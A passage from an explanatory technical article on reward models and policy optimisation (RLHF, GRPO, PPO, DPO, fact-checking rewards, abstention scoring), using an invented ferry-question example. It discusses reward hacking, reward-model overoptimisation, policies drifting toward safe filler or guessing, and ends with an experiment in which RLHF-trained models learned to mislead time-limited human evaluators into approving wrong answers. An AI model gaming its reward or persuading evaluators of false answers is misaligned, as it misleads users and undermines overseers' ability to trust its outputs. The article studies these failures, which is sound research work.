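# Reward models and policy optimisation for correct and useful answers to questions

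## Reward models, policies and what counts as a good answer

A language model is a program that reads text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and writes by drawing tokens one after another. After its first training, on enormous amounts of web text, it continues a question the way web text tends to, which is often not with an answer. Developers therefore train it further, and much of this training uses scores. The model writes answers, a separate scorer gives each one a number, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

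Researchers call the number the reward, the model that produces it the reward model, and the model under training the policy. These terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that learns from scores instead of worked examples. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the approach to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent computer science.

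An influential version appears in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained a starting model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked outputs from best to worst, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scored more highly, using about 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

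In any such scheme, training can raise the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking.

### One question through the loop

In an invented example, a user asks, "When does the Elmford ferry stop for the winter, and how do I get across after that?" The last boat sails on 31 October, and the only other crossing is a road bridge at Hale, 12 km upstream. The policy receives a web page along with the question, as search-based assistants do. The page is an old timetable that is right about the bridge but gives 15 November as the last sailing.

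Because the policy draws its tokens at random, asking it four times yields four answers:

- **A.** "The last ferry sails on 31 October. After that the only crossing is the road bridge at Hale, 12 km upstream."
- **B.** "The last ferry sails on 15 November. After that the only crossing is the road bridge at Hale, 12 km upstream."
- **C.** The same as A, with the addition that the bridge has a free car park. (It has none, though nothing on the web mentions the matter either way.)
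- **D.** "The last ferry sails on 31 October."

A strict checker gives an answer 1 if it can confirm every statement in it, and 0 otherwise. A and D score 1, and B and C score 0. The update then makes A and D somewhat more probable and B and C somewhat less probable. D gets the same reward as A, even though a traveller who relied on D in November would be stranded on the bank.

### Where the score comes from

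Most questions have no answer key. Developers therefore ask people which of two answers they prefer, and train a preference reward model to predict the choice. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, it makes the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2

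P(1 over 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training the reward model means minimising, on average over all the judged pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose a labeller prefers answer A to answer D. If the reward model scores them equally, it predicts that choice with probability 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If A scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If A scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding five points to every score changes neither, and a preference reward of zero has no meaning of its own. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores until the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0.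 It also had labellers rank between four and nine answers at a time to get more pairs from each sitting; a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

Truth affects this formula only through the labellers' choices. OpenAI asked its labellers to consider truthfulness, but in the reward model's training data, helpfulness to the user took priority where the aims conflicted. For the final evaluations of the finished policy, the company instead asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

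A language model can also act as the judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had judges score each answer with a whole number from 0 to 9. For the reward, they averaged the ten possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it, which separates answers more finely than a single digit would. Judges can also compare answers in pairs, but this takes much more computation when each question has a group of answers.

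### What training maximises

Left to chase the score alone, a policy can wander off to strange text that the reward model happens to rate highly. The standard objective therefore charges for distance:

objective = expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(policy's probability / starting model's probability) over answers the policy writes. If the starting model gave answer D a probability of 0.02 and the trained policy gives it 0.2, the log of the ratio is 2.3. Multiplying by β = 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.23, which reduces D's reward from 1 to 0.77.

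Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing into a single high-scoring reply. The optimal policy under this objective multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. The penalty depends only on distance from the starting policy, so it slows a move towards true answers as much as an equal move towards false ones.

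The choice of β varies considerably between papers. DeepSeek's paper on mathematical reasoning, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), used 0.04. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used 0.001 and 0.003 for two model sizes. Liu and colleagues set β to zero by default, which removes the penalty.

### GRPO, with numbers

The objective states what to maximise and leaves open how. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as the dominant choice for training reasoning models. GRPO draws a group of answers to one question and grades them on a curve. Each answer gets an advantage:

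advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes an answer's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The ferry scores 1, 0, 0, 1 have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1.

Suppose a more lenient checker accepts the car park, so C's score rises to 1. The mean becomes 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43.

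| Answer | Score | Advantage | Score, lenient checker | Advantage, lenient checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.73 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| D | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.58 |

Changing one score changed all four advantages. A's answer and reward are the same, but its advantage has shrunk by almost half because three of the four answers are now scored as correct. B, the only answer scored as wrong, is now discouraged much more strongly. Training used to discourage the answer with the invented car park, but now encourages it exactly as much as the good answer A.

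If all four answers score alike, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that with right-or-wrong rewards and k correct answers in a group of G, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(k(G − k))/G. They prove that this standard deviation also sets the strength of the whole update for that question, so the policy learns most from an evenly split group. Identical scores are common. If the policy answers a question correctly nine times in ten, all four answers get the same score about 66 per cent of the time. Larger groups make this less likely, and *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 answers per question.

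*OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the programmer's choice of convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by G − 1 inside the square root, as statisticians often do, turns the first set of advantages into ±0.87. A variant called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation at all, which leaves plain differences from the mean, here ±0.5 under the strict checker. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) use that variant in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*.

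### PPO and DPO

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO needs an extra network, the value model, which estimates from a half-written answer how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage reflects how much better or worse the result was than that estimate. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory, and its estimates are hard to get right because the reward usually arrives only at the last token. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of a value model. PPO also subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO adds it to the training loss as a separate term.

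In both algorithms, once an update has moved a token's probability by more than a set fraction in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not increase the objective. Liu and colleagues set this fraction at 20 per cent for decreases and 30 per cent for increases when training their judges.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with both the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can rearrange the formula for the best policy to express the reward through the policy itself, as β times the logarithm of (policy's probability / starting model's probability), plus a term that is the same for all answers to a question. Put that into the preference loss, where only differences count, and the extra term cancels:

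loss = −log σ( β log[π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] )

Here π is the policy and π₀ is the starting model. Training uses a fixed list of answer pairs and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The updates are largest for pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. The preferences can come from people or from a fact checker.

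The policy generates no new answers during this training, which saves a good deal of work compared with PPO, as *Large Language Models* (2026) notes. But if the policy starts giving a new kind of bad answer, the fixed list may contain no example of it, whereas GRPO or PPO would sample and score it. Researchers call training on a fixed list offline and training on newly sampled answers online.

### One mark for the answer, or one for each sentence

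Answer B gives the bridge's location correctly but gets the date wrong. With one reward per answer, GRPO gives every token in B the same negative advantage, so it discourages the correct sentence about the location along with the wrong date.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compares two ways to train a reward model for mathematics. An outcome-supervised reward model learns from one label for the whole solution, usually whether the final result matches the answer key. A process-supervised reward model learns from a separate label on each step, which human labellers marked as positive, negative or neutral. Its score for a solution is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each step being correct.

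That product makes sense for a derivation, in which one bad step ruins the rest, but it penalises longer answers to questions. Ten sentences that are each 95 per cent likely to be correct score 0.60, three such sentences score 0.86, and adding a sentence can never raise the score. An answer can avoid the penalty by stopping early, whereas a derivation has to reach its conclusion.

Lightman and colleagues also supervised each solution only up to its first mistake. The sentences of an ordinary answer depend on each other much less than the steps of a solution do. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) therefore label every sentence and derive the answer's score from the share of sentences that are wrong, which is half for B.

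Marks for individual sentences can also be used to train the policy directly. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* that the final token usually receives the whole reward. They instead place a reward at the end of each segment, which may be a sentence or part of one. The process-supervised form of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* gives each token the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step onwards, so it would not penalise the second sentence of B for faults in the first.

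### What "good" can mean

Two more answers to the ferry question help to separate the measures:

- **E.** "The Elmford ferry entered service in 1923, carries forty passengers and takes six minutes to cross." (All true, and all in the opening paragraph of the old timetable page.)
- **F.** "I don't know."

| Answer | Correct throughout | Faithful to the page | Factual precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
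| A | yes | no | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| B | no | yes | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| C | no | no | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| D | yes | no | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| E | yes | yes | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| F | makes no claim | makes no claim | undefined | 0 of 2 |

An answer is **correct** if what it states is true, and **faithful** if it agrees with the documents supplied with the question. Ma and colleagues had annotators label correctness and faithfulness separately, and all four combinations can occur. Answer B is faithful but incorrect because its source is out of date, while the date in answer A is correct but unfaithful. A reward for faithfulness alone would train the policy to give answers like B.

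The word "hallucination" covers failures of both kinds, and its usage differs between papers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, distinguish factual hallucination, which conflicts with facts about the world, from faithfulness hallucination, which the supplied text does not support. They use "grounding" for a single check against the supplied text when there is one, and against world knowledge otherwise. Chen, Asai and colleagues use "intrinsic" for output that conflicts with the prompt or the supplied text, and "extrinsic" for output that cannot be verified against the model's training data.

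**Factual precision** is the share of an answer's checkable claims that evidence supports. For long answers, the hallucination rate in Chen, Asai and colleagues is one minus factual precision. Precision does not measure what an answer leaves out, so D gets a perfect score with its single claim.

**Coverage** is the share of the information needed to answer the question that the answer contains. The ferry question requires a closing date and another way across. B gives the wrong date, so it gets credit only for the bridge. Measuring coverage requires a rubric that lists the information needed. Wang and colleagues divide theirs into required and optional points. An answer earns up to 0.8 in proportion to the required points it covers, and can earn the remaining 0.2 for optional points only if it covers all the required ones. If the distance to Hale is the only optional point, A scores 1.0,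 while B and D each score 0.4. B gets no credit for its correct distance because it lacks the correct closing date.

Simpler measures, such as the length of an answer or the number of true claims in it, can reward bad answers. Filler makes an answer longer, and answer E contains many true claims without being a good answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw a real case like E in an early experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes was, their model replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

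**Usefulness** is how well an answer serves the person who asked. Researchers usually measure it by asking someone which of two answers they prefer, so the result depends on who chooses. A traveller who turns up at the landing on 10 November will wish they had read A. A labeller who sees A and B next to the stale timetable may well choose B, and one who sees no page has little basis for choosing. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that its labellers did not write the prompts and could misjudge what the people who wrote them wanted. When a language model chooses, the judgement is one step further removed from the user.

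**Abstention** is declining to answer, as F does. It avoids errors but leaves the question unanswered. Whether it is good behaviour depends on whether the policy could have answered, and a score based only on the text of F can't measure that.

### How a claim checker works

Computing an answer's factual precision requires listing its claims and checking each one. This is slow for a person, so researchers have automated it. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) works in three stages. First, a language model extracts the claims from each sentence of the answer, using the question and a few neighbouring sentences as context. It replaces pronouns with names so that each claim can be understood on its own. The program then uses each claim as a Google search query and keeps up to ten results. Finally, a language model labels the claim supported or unsupported based on those results.

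The extractor should take four claims from answer C: the date of the last sailing, the bridge as the only crossing after that, its distance, and the car park. If C had also said "wrap up warm", the extractor should have skipped it, because VeriScore leaves out advice, opinion and fiction. It keeps only claims about an event or a state of the world that a reliable source could confirm. Song and colleagues introduced this filter because earlier checkers split up all the text and produced "claims" such as "3.2 is a number". One of those checkers, SAFE, turned a single statement about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, the first being that Longwood House is a place. Splitting statements this way can change an answer's precision score even when its wording stays the same.

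The label "unsupported" covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims on which the evidence is inconclusive. The car park claim falls into the second group. It is false, but a true but obscure claim would get the same label.

VeriScore combines precision with a second quantity, which it calls recall: the number of supported claims divided by a target K, with a ceiling of 1. K is the median number of claims that models make in answers of that type. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean:

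F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

or zero if no claim has support. With K at 6, answer C has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.5, and scores 0.6. K reflects how much other answers state, and nothing in it refers to the question. Six true facts about the history of the ferry would score a perfect 1.

The formula also differs between papers. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) counts all verifiable claims towards recall, supported or not, which raises C to 0.71. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets K to the median number of supported claims instead of all claims. Scores with the same name may therefore not be comparable across papers.

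Such a checker is slow, which makes it hard to use as a reward. Rajendhran and colleagues report that a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims requires 14 calls to the extraction model, 23 searches and 23 calls to the verification model, which take about 100 seconds in total. At that rate, a training step that scores a thousand answers one after another would take more than a day. To save time, Rajendhran's group uses a single model that extracts and verifies claims in one pass. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues kept the stages separate but ran them in parallel, which cut the time per answer to under five seconds.

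Chen, Asai and colleagues don't split the answer. Their verifier checks the whole answer against retrieved passages for contradictions, and the reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 otherwise. Like VeriScore, this depends on what the search finds, but VeriScore counts a claim that the passages don't mention as unsupported, while this verifier lets it pass. No passage mentions a car park at Hale, so answer C earns the full reward, as it did under the lenient checker in the GRPO example. "I don't know" also earns 1 because it contradicts nothing, though F1@K would give it 0.

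## What theory predicts about correctness and usefulness

One can write down the best policy under the KL-penalised objective without training anything: it is the starting model π₀ reweighted by exp(reward/β). Call it π*, and let Z be the sum of the reweighted probabilities before rescaling. For any other policy π, a line of algebra gives

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

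The term β log Z is the same whatever π is, and a KL divergence is zero when the two policies match and positive otherwise. So the objective is highest when π equals π*, and only then. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, call this reweighting an exponential tilt. (Their β multiplies the reward, so it is the inverse of the β used here.)

### One point for an answer without errors

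Suppose the reward is 1 for an error-free answer and 0 for any other. Reweighting then multiplies the odds of an erroneous answer by exp(−1/β), which is 0.135 at β = 0.5. If 40 per cent of the starting model's answers to a question contain an error, the odds of an error fall from 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 to 0.09, which leaves about 8 per cent of answers erroneous.

The table applies this to the ferry question, with invented starting probabilities.

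| Answer | Starting model | Optimum, perfect checker | Optimum, checker that misses the car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right and complete) | 30% | 46% | 38% |
| B (wrong date) | 25% | 5% | 4% |
| C (invented car park) | 15% | 3% | 19% |
| D (right, half the question) | 20% | 31% | 26% |
| F ("I don't know") | 10% | 15% | 13% |

A remains one and a half times as likely as D, because both probabilities rose by the same factor. Chen, Asai and colleagues prove in general that their contradiction-based reward makes answers with errors less likely and preserves the relative probabilities of the rest. They argue that this helps a model keep its other abilities. The result is neutral for usefulness, because D and "I don't know" become more likely by the same factor as A.

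In the last column, where the checker finds no contradiction in C, the theorem protects C along with the true answers.

Graded rewards change the proportions among correct answers. If a judge gives one correct answer 0.9 and an equally correct one 0.8 because of its phrasing, then at β = 0.01 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the first over the second by about 22,000.

The formula applies to each question separately, so questions that are hard for the starting model remain hard. If the starting model answers a question wrongly 99 per cent of the time, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 still answers it wrongly 93 per cent of the time.

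### Why error-free answers tend to be short

Long answers are less likely to be free of errors, so a reward for error-free answers favours short ones even though it does not measure length directly. If each claim is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, 5 claims are all right with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, and 20 claims with probability 0.12. Suppose the starting model writes answers of these two lengths equally often. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy writes the short kind 73 per cent of the time. As β goes to zero, this share approaches a limit of 0.59/(0.59 + 0.12), or 83 per cent, because the policy approaches the starting model with its erroneous answers removed.

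Chen, Asai and colleagues got very short, uninformative answers with β at 0.001, and raising it to 0.003 prevented them. At both values exp(−1/β) is zero to more than a hundred decimal places, so the optimal policies are practically the same and the difference must come from how training proceeds.

The 0.9ⁿ estimate depends heavily on the assumption that claims are independent. A model that confuses a person with a namesake one time in ten, and otherwise makes no mistakes, gets each claim right 90 per cent of the time, but it also gets the whole answer right 90 per cent of the time, at any length. Real errors probably fall between this case and full independence. If a model states its surest facts first, later claims are riskier, and the chance that the whole answer is correct falls faster with length than 0.9ⁿ.

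If every claim in an answer has a 90 per cent chance of being correct, the expected factual precision, or share of claims that are correct, is 0.9 at any length. But if some claims are more reliable than others, a policy that can tell which is most likely to be correct maximises its expected precision by stating only that one. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues point out that an answer with one correct fact and an answer with fifty correct facts both have perfect precision, but the first is far easier to produce. With independent claims that are each 90 per cent likely to be correct, all fifty would be correct in about one of every 200 attempts.

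### When another claim pays

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues score precision as F/(T + 1), where F is the number of supported claims and T the total. They add the 1 to avoid dividing by zero, but it also affects length. Suppose the policy adds one more claim, which has probability q of being supported. The expected score becomes (F + q)/(T + 2), and this is an improvement if

(F + q)(T + 1) > F(T + 2), that is, if q > F/(T + 1)

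Adding a claim raises the expected score when the claim's chance of being supported exceeds the answer's current score. With 9 supported claims out of 10, that threshold is 9/11, or 82 per cent. For an answer whose claims are all supported, it is 50 per cent after one claim, 80 per cent after four and 95 per cent after nineteen. Under plain precision, F/T, the threshold would be 100 per cent in all three cases, so adding claims could never improve on an answer with a single supported claim.

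If every claim is 90 per cent reliable, an answer's expected score is 0.45 with one claim, 0.75 with five and 0.86 with twenty. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the expected scores for the same answers are 0.90, 0.59 and 0.12, which reverses their ranking.

The threshold does not depend on the question, and a claim that is certain to pass always meets it, so this reward also encourages safe filler. Results from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues are consistent with this. When they trained on this term alone, the number of supported claims rose, but a GPT-4o judge preferred the new answers to the starting model's less than half the time.

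Their full reward has two more terms:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × [1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's own, otherwise 0]

The λ term pays for detail and lowers the bar to

q > [F/(T + 1)] / [1 + λ(T + 2) log((F + 2)/(F + 1))]

For 9 supported claims out of 10, λ = 0.01 lowers the break-even probability for an eleventh claim only from 82 to 81 per cent, while λ = 0.1 lowers it to 73 per cent. Only the μ term depends on relevance. With μ = 0.1 and λ = 0, an eleventh claim that is irrelevant but certain to be supported adds 0.015 to the precision term. Adding it therefore raises the expected reward unless it lowers the chance of winning the comparison by more than 15 percentage points. The gain is smaller in longer answers. After 30 supported claims out of 30, a drop of about one percentage point cancels it.

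### When answering beats "I don't know"

Suppose a right answer earns +2, an abstention +1 and a wrong answer −1. If a policy's answer is right with probability p, answering earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average. This is more than the 1 point for abstaining only if p is above two-thirds.

Adding a constant to all three scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, does not change this threshold. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use this to rescale such rules to a standard form that gives 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining when p exceeds t. Adding 1 to the scores above and dividing by 3 gives t = 2/3. An equivalent rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for each error, which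 is 2 points here. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deducts 4 points per error, which makes answering worthwhile above 80 per cent confidence.

The scale of the rewards matters once there is a KL penalty, because tripling every reward has the same effect as dividing β by three. Adjusting the abstention reward in training changes how often the model abstains. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate abstention rewards reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

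In the reward that Chen, Asai and colleagues use, an abstention earns as much as a right answer. Then t = 1, no question clears the threshold, and only the KL penalty keeps the policy answering. How well it does so depends on what the policy can tell apart. The reweighting formula assumes that training can raise the right answer and lower the wrong ones separately, which amounts to knowing the answer. Suppose instead that the policy can only choose whether to answer, and that its answers to a given question are right with probability p. The best policy of this kind multiplies its starting odds of answering by

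exp(−(1 − p)/β)

If a model starts out answering 95 per cent of the time and β = 0.1, the optimal policy still answers 92 per cent of the time when p is 0.95, but only 11 per cent of the time when p is 0.5, which would be sensible. With β = 0.001, it would abstain more than half the time unless p were above 0.997.

Chen, Asai and colleagues used that value, and their 8-billion-parameter model still answered 45 per cent of the questions in PopQA, a set of short questions about named entities. They stopped training whenever the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10 per cent. Early stopping must have had much of the effect that the derivation attributes to the KL penalty.

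### Why accuracy-only grading encourages guessing

Many tests of language models give 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know", so the threshold is zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model's beliefs, because at least one answer must have some chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit at most. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that even a blind guess beats abstaining on multiple-choice tests, while on open questions the model needs some idea of the answer for guessing to be better.

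Developers use these scores to choose data, methods and finished models, so the scores shape models even when they never serve as a reward. Kalai and colleagues showed that judging by accuracy alone would lead a team to reject a useful safeguard, which is to ask the model twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, this safeguard lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71 to 61 per cent, but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 under a rule that deducts one point per error.

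Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that classifying answers only as correct, wrong or abstaining leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess October".

Grading is only part of the explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a preprint by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025). The preprint also derives a lower bound on errors after the first stage of training, before any reward is applied. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, a model that reproduces the statistics of its text should get at least about 20 per cent wrong.

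*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that incentives cannot solve the problem, because a language model cannot detect when it lacks grounds for a statement. On this view, it would learn "I don't know" as one more pattern of words and could not determine when to use it. The strong form of this claim does not fit the evidence. After training, the model of Chen, Asai and colleagues was right on 40 per cent of the PopQA questions it answered, up from 22 per cent before, so it mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. But the effect of a scoring rule is still limited by how well a model can judge its own reliability.

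Models are often poor at judging whether their answers are correct. When Kalai and colleagues told four leading models of late 2025 that errors carried a penalty equivalent to 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had abstained every time. Reinforcement learning may be part of the cause. In OpenAI's data on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards.

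### Correctness, approval and the learned reward

Everything so far assumes a reward that measures correctness. A preference reward model estimates people's approval, which can differ from correctness, and the learned score can also differ from people's actual approval.

The gap between approval and correctness would remain even if the reward model predicted labellers' preferences perfectly. Suppose that labellers who see the stale timetable prefer answer B, which has the wrong date, to answer A 60 per cent of the time. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model scores B above A by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The optimal policy then multiplies the odds of B over A by exp(0.41/β), or 1.5 to the power 1/β, which is a factor of 58 at β = 0.1. A policy that initially gave the two answers equally often would now choose B over A 98 per cent of the time. More labels would make the estimate of 60 per cent more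 precise but would not remove the preference for B.

The other gap arises because a reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons and has to extrapolate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this gap in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, on which they trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score, which rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising.

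Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score:

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b log d)

best-of-n: gain = d(a − b d)

Best-of-n means drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest learned score. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the derivative is zero at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain peaks. The gain falls back to zero when d is e times its value at the peak, which makes the KL divergence about 7.4 times as large. For best-of-n, the gain falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

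Random noise in the learned score cannot explain the fall. If noise and true quality are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, true quality keeps rising, at half the rate of the learned score. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. In their example, longer answers are always better in that data, so the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Training then produces answers far longer than those for which this is true. They had seen policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

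Larger reward models postponed the decline. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion, but did not overoptimise more. The KL penalty acted like early stopping. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

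Methods that learn directly from preference pairs, such as DPO, have no separate reward model but are still subject to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

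How far can one safely optimise, then? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat training as picking from a pool of answers whose true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, they prove that no method can gain more than

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of the pool that is relevant to a given prompt. The limit on divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies about 0.7 more units of KL divergence. Doubling the achievable gain requires roughly the fourth power of the data, so a thousand comparisons would have to become a trillion. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the square-root-of-logarithm form explained 97 to 99 per cent of the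 variation. The gold model again stands for approval, so the bound concerns how well training can please the labeller, whether or not the labeller is right.

A judge's most dangerous errors may barely affect its average error rate. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a judge that is accurate on ordinary answers but overrates a few rare bad ones. Suppose the starting model gives a bad answer once in a thousand times, and the judge scores it one point above a good answer. The judge looks nearly perfect on a random sample, but at β = 0.1 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a bad answer by exp(10), about 22,000, and gives bad answers 96 per cent of the time. They propose collecting expert labels on answers that an optimised model might plausibly produce, including ones the starting model almost never writes.

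### Where real training departs from the formula

The all-or-nothing formula predicts far fewer errors than remain after training. At β = 0.001, it predicts almost no errors on any question that the starting model sometimes answers correctly. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained a model with that value, and its error rate on two short-answer tests fell from 61 to 28 per cent. On a single question, a drop of that size would be optimal at a β of about 0.7, roughly 700 times the value they used.

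GRPO also optimises something slightly different from the objective. It divides the advantage by a standard deviation that shrinks as errors become rare. At 8 per cent errors the standard deviation is about 0.28, and dividing by it is equivalent to cutting β from 0.5 to 0.14, so training would not settle at the 8 per cent computed above. The version given by Chen, Asai and colleagues also divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. Each token of a short correct answer therefore gets stronger reinforcement than a token of a long correct one, and each token of a long wrong answer gets a weaker penalty than a token of a short wrong one.

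The formula reweights every possible answer, but GRPO learns only from those it samples. If the right answer has a probability of one in a thousand, a group of 64 answers contains it about 6 per cent of the time, and a group of four about 0.4 per cent.

Finally, the proof that error-free answers keep their proportions assumes that the probability of each answer to each question can be adjusted separately, but a language model uses the same weights for all of them. An update that makes "15 November" less likely as an answer about the Elmford ferry can also make the model less likely to state dates it reliably gets right.

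## What people approve of, in experiments and in deployed chatbots

A policy trained for approval moves towards whatever its judges approve of, so it matters how often people approve of wrong answers and whether training raises that rate. Measuring this takes questions with known answers and judges who do not know them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran an experiment of this kind. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the family of methods that OpenAI used for InstructGPT.)

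### Three minutes per answer

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens. For each question, three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer. Wen's team kept two options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and had a model pick one and argue for it. The model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 that had first been trained to imitate 531 examples of answers with arguments.

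The team then trained it with PPO against one of two reward models. The task-specific one had learned from people's ratings of arguments about such questions, and the general one from 38,716 votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two models and pick the better one.

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the model's answers to 250 sampled questions from before and after it was trained. Wen's team had hired 45 and dropped those who did badly in a trial round, especially those who agreed with the model blindly. Evaluators saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to state how likely the model was to be right, in steps of 25 per cent. Anything above 50 per cent counted as approval. Evaluators were paid $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for any other. They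 did not know which version of the model they were judging, and none saw the same question twice.

| | Task-specific reward | Chatbot Arena reward |
|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

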